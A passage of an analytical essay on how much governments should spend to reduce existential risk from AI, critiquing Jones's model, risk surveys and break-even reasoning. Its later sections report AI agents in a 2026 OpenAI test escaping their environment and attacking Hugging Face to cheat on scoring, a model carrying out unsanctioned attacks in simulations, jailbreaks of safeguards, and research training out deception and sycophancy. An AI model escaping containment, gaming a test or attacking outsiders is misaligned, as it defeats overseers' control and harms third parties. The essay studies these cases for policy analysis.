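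The cause is that Jones measures spending in units of ten years' GDP but the value of life in units of one year's consumption. The baseline result has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, more than two and a half times what Jones says removing all the removable risk would be worth.

Consistent units make the value of life in the formula a tenth as large, which has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget in the baseline is then zero. The 15.8% budget is now best at an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% budget at a risk of 5%. Some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates could still justify budgets as large as his, but his own 1% could not unless the money would achieve more than he assumes.

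The rough estimate also shrinks, because its 1.8% of a year's consumption, about $1,000 per person, covers the whole period. Over ten years that is $100 per person a year, or $33 billion a year for 330 million people, which is still about 3,000 times what CAISI gets. The economists Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, and Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, comment on the paper without mentioning the mismatch. Jones kept the same test in his August 2025 slides.

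Jones expects spending to reduce the risk only slightly, as the invented billion-dollar example shows. In his baseline, the first $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about one in 9 million. That would save 37 of the country's 330 million people in expectation, while the hospitals would save 400. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but Jones's formula gives only 0.0045 points for the same amount. Shulman and Thornley's package isn't confined to AI, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and no measurement supports Jones's figure any more than theirs. Still, a gap of more than 20 times is enough to turn a good investment into a bad one.

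### What the simulations can't settle

The simulations are meant to deal with this ignorance, but their ranges are also assumptions. When Jones raises the upper limit on initial risk from 2% to 10%, the average best share rises from 8.1% to 20.7%, and the proportion of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33.1% to 12.8%. The 65.1% is therefore the proportion of runs, drawn from his chosen ranges, in which spending at least 1% of GDP is best, and only someone who thinks those ranges describe what we know about AI can treat it as a probability.

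A government has to pick one budget before it knows the inputs, so it should compare each budget's certain cost with its benefit averaged over all the possibilities. In each run of the model, however, the country knows the inputs and picks the best budget for them. The average of those budgets can differ from the best single budget, so a government shouldn't simply spend the average, even if it accepts the model's input ranges.

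Jones's formula, as written, gives a best budget of 15.8% if his baseline is right and zero if mitigation achieves nothing. If the first case has a 10% chance and the second 90%, the average of these budgets is 1.6%. But the best single budget is zero, because the first dollar returns about $4.20 in the baseline and therefore only 42 cents on average. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 7.9% and the best single budget is 8.3%. Jones doesn't report the best single budget for his ranges, and the average can't be used in its place.

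Gilson quotes him as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he can't say exactly what it is. He ends his August slides by calling a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, straightforward to justify. That figure is lower than his averages.

Mitigation in the model is anything that reduces consumption and lowers the risk, so none of these sums is a budget for research alone. Jones's slides mention, as possible strategies, slowing AI down while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. This is a problem for the model, because income in it stays the same whatever the country does about safety. He also puts all AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP on safety would be many times that,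 and laboratories could hardly spend it all on research. Most of it would have to be growth that the country gave up by developing AI more slowly.

### Covid-19 and asteroids as benchmarks

Jones motivates his model with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. He suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

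Jones says the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was relatively short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the 4% prevented, which one would need to know to judge whether the money was well spent. Lashkari adds that the deaths and the costs of the response were clear for Covid, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the investment would be. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, while a country that makes AI safer protects everyone else as much as itself.

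She proposes asteroid defence as a closer parallel, since it also guards against the death of everyone. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that this spending halved the danger, which would lower the chance of a collision that wipes out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that would save about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with the $7.5 million per life used in Jones's model.

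Her figure treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill the whole country. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the price to about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million. Counting more than ten years of protection would lower it again. So governments seem to pay much less to prevent extinction than to prevent the same number of separate deaths.

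What governments do is only weak evidence of what they should do. Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because people really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to grasp. The second explanation would make the low spending a mistake. She accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. But if a government set its AI budget using the value per life implied by its spending on asteroid defence, that value would be about a tenth of the one Jones uses.

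### Growiec and Prettner: paying for complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner who cares about human welfare would accept in exchange for the growth that transformative AI could bring. They also ask how much that planner would pay to remove the risk if AI can't be stopped. They have in mind AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and then takes over the decisions that run the economy.

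Let *W*₀ be total welfare if this never happens and the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and *W*ₐ total welfare if it happens and goes well. If AI kills everyone at once with probability *p*, expected welfare with AI is (1 − *p*) × *W*ₐ. The planner accepts AI as long as this exceeds *W*₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

*p* = 1 − *W*₀ / *W*ₐ.

In their preferred case AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and *θ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1.5. The planner then tolerates a risk of 0.28%. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

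The figure is low because, when *θ* is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise it past. In this calibration people are already so close to the ceiling that 30% growth adds only 0.28% to total welfare. At *θ* = 1 there is no ceiling and the tolerable risk rises to 45%, while at *θ* = 2 it falls to about 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner argue that most estimates of individual risk aversion put *θ* above 1, but they advise caution because nobody knows whether such estimates apply to the survival of humanity.

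How close people are to the ceiling also depends on where the model sets subsistence, the level of consumption at which wellbeing is zero. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars and subsistence is set at one dollar a year. If subsistence were a hundredth of today's consumption, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of 6.2%. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a reasonable planner would accept.

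The model also leaves out longer lives, which could matter more than higher consumption. In an earlier model that Jones summarises in his slides, AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People with *θ* of 2 or 3 accept at most a 2% risk of this. If AI also cures enough diseases to halve mortality, even those with *θ* = 3 accept a risk of about 25%, because to them dying from AI is no worse than dying of cancer.

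For the second question, Growiec and Prettner set *θ* to 1, which means their planner would give up less. They consider a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk that an AI that starts with good goals turns out to be uncorrectable and causes extinction after 50 years. To remove both risks, the planner would permanently give up at least 10% of annual consumption. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%.

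These percentages measure something different from Jones's, though they look similar. Jones calculates how much to spend on an imperfect remedy, and his country stops spending when the next dollar would remove too little risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate what a planner would pay for complete safety, so they assume that the spending works. They also value the future by the consumption it would bring under very fast growth, while Jones uses the value that officials put on an average American life today. Their 10% is the most that complete safety would be worth under such growth, so a government should pay less for partial safety.

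They say that the 10% figure holds even for Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction below 0.01%. But the two 1% risks apply only if transformative AI arrives and takes over. Their own illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of both at 0.5%, which lowers the overall risk to about 0.01%. Someone who agrees with him faces about a two-hundredth of the risk that paying 10% of consumption would remove. Before knowing whether AI will take over, that person would pay far less than 10%.

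### When to spend, and spending measured in computing power

Other models cover how safety spending should change over time. In Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the resources a society devotes to safety. As people grow richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so they move resources into safety. Jones describes their picture of the present as a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to be in danger but too poor to spend enough on reducing it. Growing faster may then be safer, because it shortens the dangerous period. This holds only if safety spending can reduce the danger as fast as growth creates it, and many people fear that with AI it can't.

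*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives the opposite advice on timing. Gan finds that an AI company should do much of its safety work early, since knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. The budget in this model is computing power, which the company divides between serving customers, building stronger models and making them safer. More safety research therefore means worse service for customers or slower progress, a much narrower loss than the hospital care a government gives up.

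His scenario covers 18 months of very rapid progress, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if nothing changes. Moving enough computing power to safety research that customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These effects are far larger than in Jones's model, where spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

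The effects are that large because Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he writes that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of the danger it removes. He also examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises, however computing power is divided.

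## Whether the probability of catastrophe can guide a budget

The probabilities of catastrophe given by Jones (1%), Ord (10% over a century) and LeCun (0.01%) lead to very different budgets. None of the three is based on a count of past disasters. Most such estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, or one person's argument about how the technology will develop.

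### Surveys, panels and individual estimates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A second question, about humans failing to control advanced AI, had a median answer of 10%. Extinction through loss of control is one of the outcomes the first question covers, so it can't be more probable than all of them together, and the wording alone seems to have doubled the median.

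AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures include permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, so they overstate the probability these researchers assign to extinction alone.

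Nine in ten people did not reply, so the sample could be skewed in either direction. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Selection can make a large difference. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers in 2023, their mean was 50.5%.

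Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* says people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. But even a perfect survey would measure only what researchers believe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and found that their estimates barely changed when they reasoned for longer. The models' training data probably included the survey results, which many researchers have also read.

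Forecasting panels try to improve on surveys by choosing people with a good record and having them debate. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with proven skill at predicting events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The table compares their answers with those from the surveys.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
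|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | Answers from 0% to 100% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% | About a quarter gave at least 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from about 0% to 1% |

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and worried participants put it at 25%, 250 times as high. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

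Individual estimates are harder still to compare. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within a decade. He also considers the current risk low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and names no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A government can't average these three estimates because they don't share a time period or the same conditions.

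Some people estimate the risk by putting a probability on each step towards disaster, such as someone building a very capable system and then losing control of it, and multiplying the probabilities. Bates does this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and gets about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warns that the average misleads when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

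His warning is sensible for describing the disagreement, but an expected-value calculation requires the average. A government that gave every respondent in the 2024 survey equal weight would have to use 18.3%, not 10%. That average depends heavily on a few extreme answers. If one respondent in a hundred switched from 0% to 100%, it would rise by one percentage point, which equals the entire risk in Jones's baseline.

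### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), both computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these probability estimates. They do not object to academic forecasting, or to a company relying on forecasts. But a state must be able to justify the burdens it imposes on people, and it can't do so with an estimate that nobody can explain. They consider three ways such an estimate might be explained.

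One way to estimate a probability is from past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. For extinction through AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few of them to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

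A probability could rest on a reliable causal model instead of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nuclear test data and some physics indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Chevalier could therefore start her asteroid calculation from a measured danger. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when machines will match the computing power of the human brain, but their estimates rest on shaky assumptions and have no bearing on whether people would keep control.

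The remaining reason to accept an estimate is trust in the forecaster. Having called many elections correctly is a reason to trust someone about the next election, but not about whether aliens will land this year. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

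The figure of a hundred million questions is misleading, because the two forecasters in their example answer different sets of questions, and luck in which questions each one gets obscures the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough to detect that difference. Roughly 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable in principle. But nobody can collect a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction through AI, so their conclusion about this risk still stands.

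Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, so anyone with only a vague range in mind has reason to report its upper end. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof.

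### Replies to the objection

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. To a Bayesian, a probability expresses how confident someone is, given what they know, and needs no record of past cases. This is a fair account of probability but a weak reply, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They deny that anyone has good enough grounds for a probability of AI catastrophe to base policy on it.

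A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would increase the danger, yet Narayanan and Kapoor claim both. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

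Another commenter argues that estimates of AI risk are hard to use in budgeting because there is no baseline without safety work. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an impact if people do nothing, then how far a defence programme would lower it. AI companies, however, work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell, so an estimate of 10% already includes a guess about how much safety work people will do. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can give different figures because one expects governments to spend more. A forecaster might even give a low estimate because they assume the programme under discussion will go ahead.

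The objection is also weaker against research than against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind rules such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would take something away from particular people and companies. Research spending costs each taxpayer a little, and governments can stop it. They do include increasing safety spending by orders of magnitude among the policies that would need better evidence, and the money could otherwise be spent on treating patients. But governments routinely fund research without knowing how likely it is to succeed.

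Their own test is whether a policy would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and it sorts safety projects fairly well. Checking whether a model helps criminals break into computers passes easily. The research in the billion-dollar example fails because it is defined as useful only if a catastrophe is coming.

### What the agent attacks of 2026 add

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind, but more has appeared since they wrote. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. According to Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200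 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the OpenAI researchers in charge of the test didn't know the attack was happening, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

These attacks are evidence against the view that agents would never break out of a test, work together or harm outsiders without instructions. A chain of probabilities like Bates's includes steps of that kind, and people who assigned those steps very low probabilities should raise them.

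The later steps have hardly changed. The agents were trying to get a test score, not power over people, and breaking into a company's servers falls far short of killing millions. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites a 2025 report from the research institute RAND, which concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND's researchers added that this could change if AI gained unauthorised access to those systems. The July attack shows that agents will seek unauthorised access, but not that they could get past safeguards that strict.

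The incidents also don't provide a frequency. To calculate one, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tests had nothing go wrong, and the result would be a rate of break-ins, not of catastrophes.

Bayes' rule shows how far a single incident should move an estimate. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance, and that an attack like this one is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. The rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by five, which gives 5 to 99, or 4.8%. If the same person thinks careless testing makes such attacks equally likely in both worlds, the multiplier is one and the estimate stays at 1%. Nobody has measured the multiplier, so two people can read the same investigation and reasonably disagree about how much to change their estimates.

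Researchers answered the 2024 survey a year and a half before the attack, so it doesn't reflect any effect the attack had on their views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a smaller poll from October 2026, in which Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Of these, 30.4% found it highly plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can tell whether the incidents changed researchers' views. A budget office also couldn't use these answers to calculate expected harm, because a plausibility rating isn't a probability.

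The attacks matter most to safety budgets as ordinary harm. Intrusions into real companies have victims and costs, and officials can count them if they recur. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. The attacks now give research on containing agents a justification that would satisfy her and doesn't depend on anyone's probability of doom.

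### Whether Knightian uncertainty exists

Narayanan and Kapoor say the probability estimates are too poor to use. Phillips-Robins holds that officials bet on some probability whenever they choose a policy, drawing on a long-standing view in economics. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they had assigned a probability to every event. In Phillips-Robins's example, New Yorkers may deny that anyone can know the chance of an attack on the subway tomorrow, but by taking the train they show that they consider it negligible.

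The stronger betting argument is that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. Someone who pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens, and 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.05 for a guaranteed $1. To avoid a certain loss like this, known as a Dutch book, a person must set prices for the two tickets that add up to $1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one.

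This shows that the prices must be consistent with each other, but not that they are good estimates. Someone who prices both tickets at 50 cents is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone who prices them at 0.01 cents and 99.99 cents. A person can also stay safe by declining to bet, or by buying only at a very low price and selling only at a very high one, which is the idea behind rules that use a range of probabilities. Phillips-Robins concedes that people can refuse a bet, though they can't avoid making a decision.

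In the billion-dollar example, a government that chooses the hospitals acts as if the probability *p* that the research prevents a catastrophe were below about 1.2 in a million, and a government that chooses the research acts as if *p* were higher. But the choice doesn't show how far *p* is from that threshold, and it may reflect lobbying, habit or an approaching election rather than any view about AI.

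The philosopher Jon Elster accepts that one can always extract a probability from someone, but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. A political scientist could be made to name the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on the answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that an observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, for instance about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

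Elster and Sunstein seem to me to have the better of this exchange where advice to a government is concerned.

An observer infers a revealed probability from a choice already made, so it can't tell a government what to choose. Sunstein still thinks governments rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty, and that officials can often put bounds on a probability even when they can't say where it lies within them.

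Treating every state as equally likely does not solve the problem, and Sunstein calls the method arbitrary. In the billion-dollar example, it would make *p* one in three, so the research would save 110 million people in expectation. If someone then divides "no catastrophe" into ten uneventful futures, there are twelve states and *p* drops to one in twelve, though nobody has learned anything.

Lohn proposes that experts report their ignorance separately, by dividing 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 25%, 75% and 0%, which would imply full knowledge of the odds. The same expert might instead mean 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, since the evidence for and against is still in the ratio of one to three. A minister would want to know which one the expert meant. The second answer is more honest about AI, but it leaves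 the minister with almost no evidence for or against a catastrophe.

### Break-even analysis with bounds

Upper and lower bounds on costs and benefits are sometimes enough to settle a decision. In one of Sunstein's cases, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can assign probabilities within that range, but the regulation is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In another case, a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so banning it would be a mistake.

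Break-even analysis fails when the break-even point lies inside the range. Sunstein imagines two cases it can't decide. In one, a technology has benefits of $900 million and a wide spectrum of very serious possible harms of unknown probability. In the other, costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, and the possible costs include human extinction. For such cases he is willing to consider maximin, mainly where avoiding the worst outcome doesn't mean giving up a great deal.

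The threshold in the billion-dollar example is 1.2 in a million, and three sets of bounds on *p* show the possibilities:

| Bounds on *p* | Lives the research saves in expectation | Better choice than saving 400 patients? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,300 to 330,000 | Yes, throughout |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million | 3 to 330 | No, throughout |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 33 to 3,300 | Depends where *p* lies |

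Surveys and tournaments estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which is only one of the two unknowns in *p*. Dividing the threshold by each estimate gives the share of that chance the research would have to remove to match the hospitals. The calculation treats every estimate as the chance that everyone in the country dies, which overstates the expected deaths implied by the survey figure.

| Chance of catastrophe | Source of the estimate | Share the research must remove |
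|---|---|---|
| 10% | Median AI researcher, 2024 | 1 part in 82,500 |
| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | 1 part in 25,000 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 1 part in 3,100 |
| 0.1% | Sceptics in the study Lohn cites | 1 part in 825 |
| 0.01% | LeCun's upper limit | 1 part in 83 |
| 0.0001% | Illustration | More than the whole risk |

Even if the probability of catastrophe is only 0.1%, as sceptics estimate, the research would have to achieve fairly little to justify spending $1 billion, provided the money can achieve anything at all. The dispute over whether the probability is 0.1% or 25% therefore matters less for this choice than its prominence suggests.

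But a government that accepts that the danger is at least 0.1% still has no lower bound on *p*, since the research might remove none of the danger or even add to it. *p* could then be anywhere from zero or less to well above the threshold, so break-even analysis gives no answer. Better estimates of the chance of catastrophe wouldn't change this. The government would need evidence that $1 billion of safety research removes at least 1/825 of the danger.

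## How much risk safety research removes

Safety funding lowers catastrophic risk only if several things happen in turn. The money has to pay for researchers and computing power, the researchers have to find something useful, AI developers have to adopt it, and their systems then have to fail less often in ways that could kill people. There is fairly good evidence for the early steps but very little for the last, so nobody can say whether $1 billion removes 1/825 of the risk.

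### From money to researchers

Governments can buy research effort. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full applications and funded 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and AISI has also recruited more than 100 technical staff.

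Much less is known about what the money achieved. AISI doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of the 60 projects, but it announced the grants only in February 2026, so one would be early. The United States has an older programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for which the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million together with two philanthropic funders. Its stated objective is to foster basic research that leads to safe AI systems. Good papers would meet that objective even if they made no one safer, and there seems to be no public evaluation of this programme's effect on risk either. An evaluator would also have to know what the same researchers would have worked on without the grants.

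### The automated researchers study

An August 2026 study in which AI systems did the research provides better evidence that effort produces findings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. These include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

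For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published methods, proposed one and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, where 0 meant no improvement and 1 a perfect result. It combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark got zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

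Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods mostly worked in Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures in up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the one with the highest score, which partly rewards luck, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans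 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Another test was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score, and the final result was also measured with Petri, so the 65% is not evidence about failures that Petri doesn't test for.

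The agents relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. They closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with a literature review and 20.7% without one, though Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once. Automated researchers may therefore make published research more valuable instead of replacing it, which is a point in favour of public grants.

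*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported in March that a similar agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. However, both studies came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.

### From findings to the systems people use

Most of the evidence that developers adopt such findings comes from interested parties. Anthropic says its research fellows' work was a key component of the safeguards it deployed under ASL-3, one of the stricter levels of its safety policy. The UK government claims that the AI Security Institute (AISI) strengthens safeguards in real systems, and AISI points out that developers keep working with it after tests of more than 30 models. These claims are plausible, but they don't show what the companies would have done without the research.

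The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured how hard safeguards are to break. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes attempts by its experts to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. They broke the older model's safeguards after 10 minutes of work and the newer one's after more than seven hours. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. More capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards, since general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

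This is the best sign so far that spending on safety changes deployed systems. But most of the money came from the companies themselves, and AISI had no comparison group. Progress was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. AISI also doesn't treat a successful jailbreak as a measure of danger, since the model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

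Some failures may be getting more common. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody knows how GPT-6 Astra would have behaved without safety research, so this finding doesn't prove that the research is useless.

To connect safeguards with mass death, researchers have had to ask people for their judgement. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's answers were:

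| Scenario | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| No special assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with jailbreak protection and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the dangerous scenario, the two measures together would remove about two-thirds of the risk, hundreds of times the 1/825 that the research needs to achieve. But the experts assumed the measures were in place. They didn't estimate how much research money would help put them in place, and screening DNA orders isn't AI safety research. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is also far smaller than a global catastrophe. The experts' knowledge of AI was also limited. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

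### Why test results don't measure catastrophic risk

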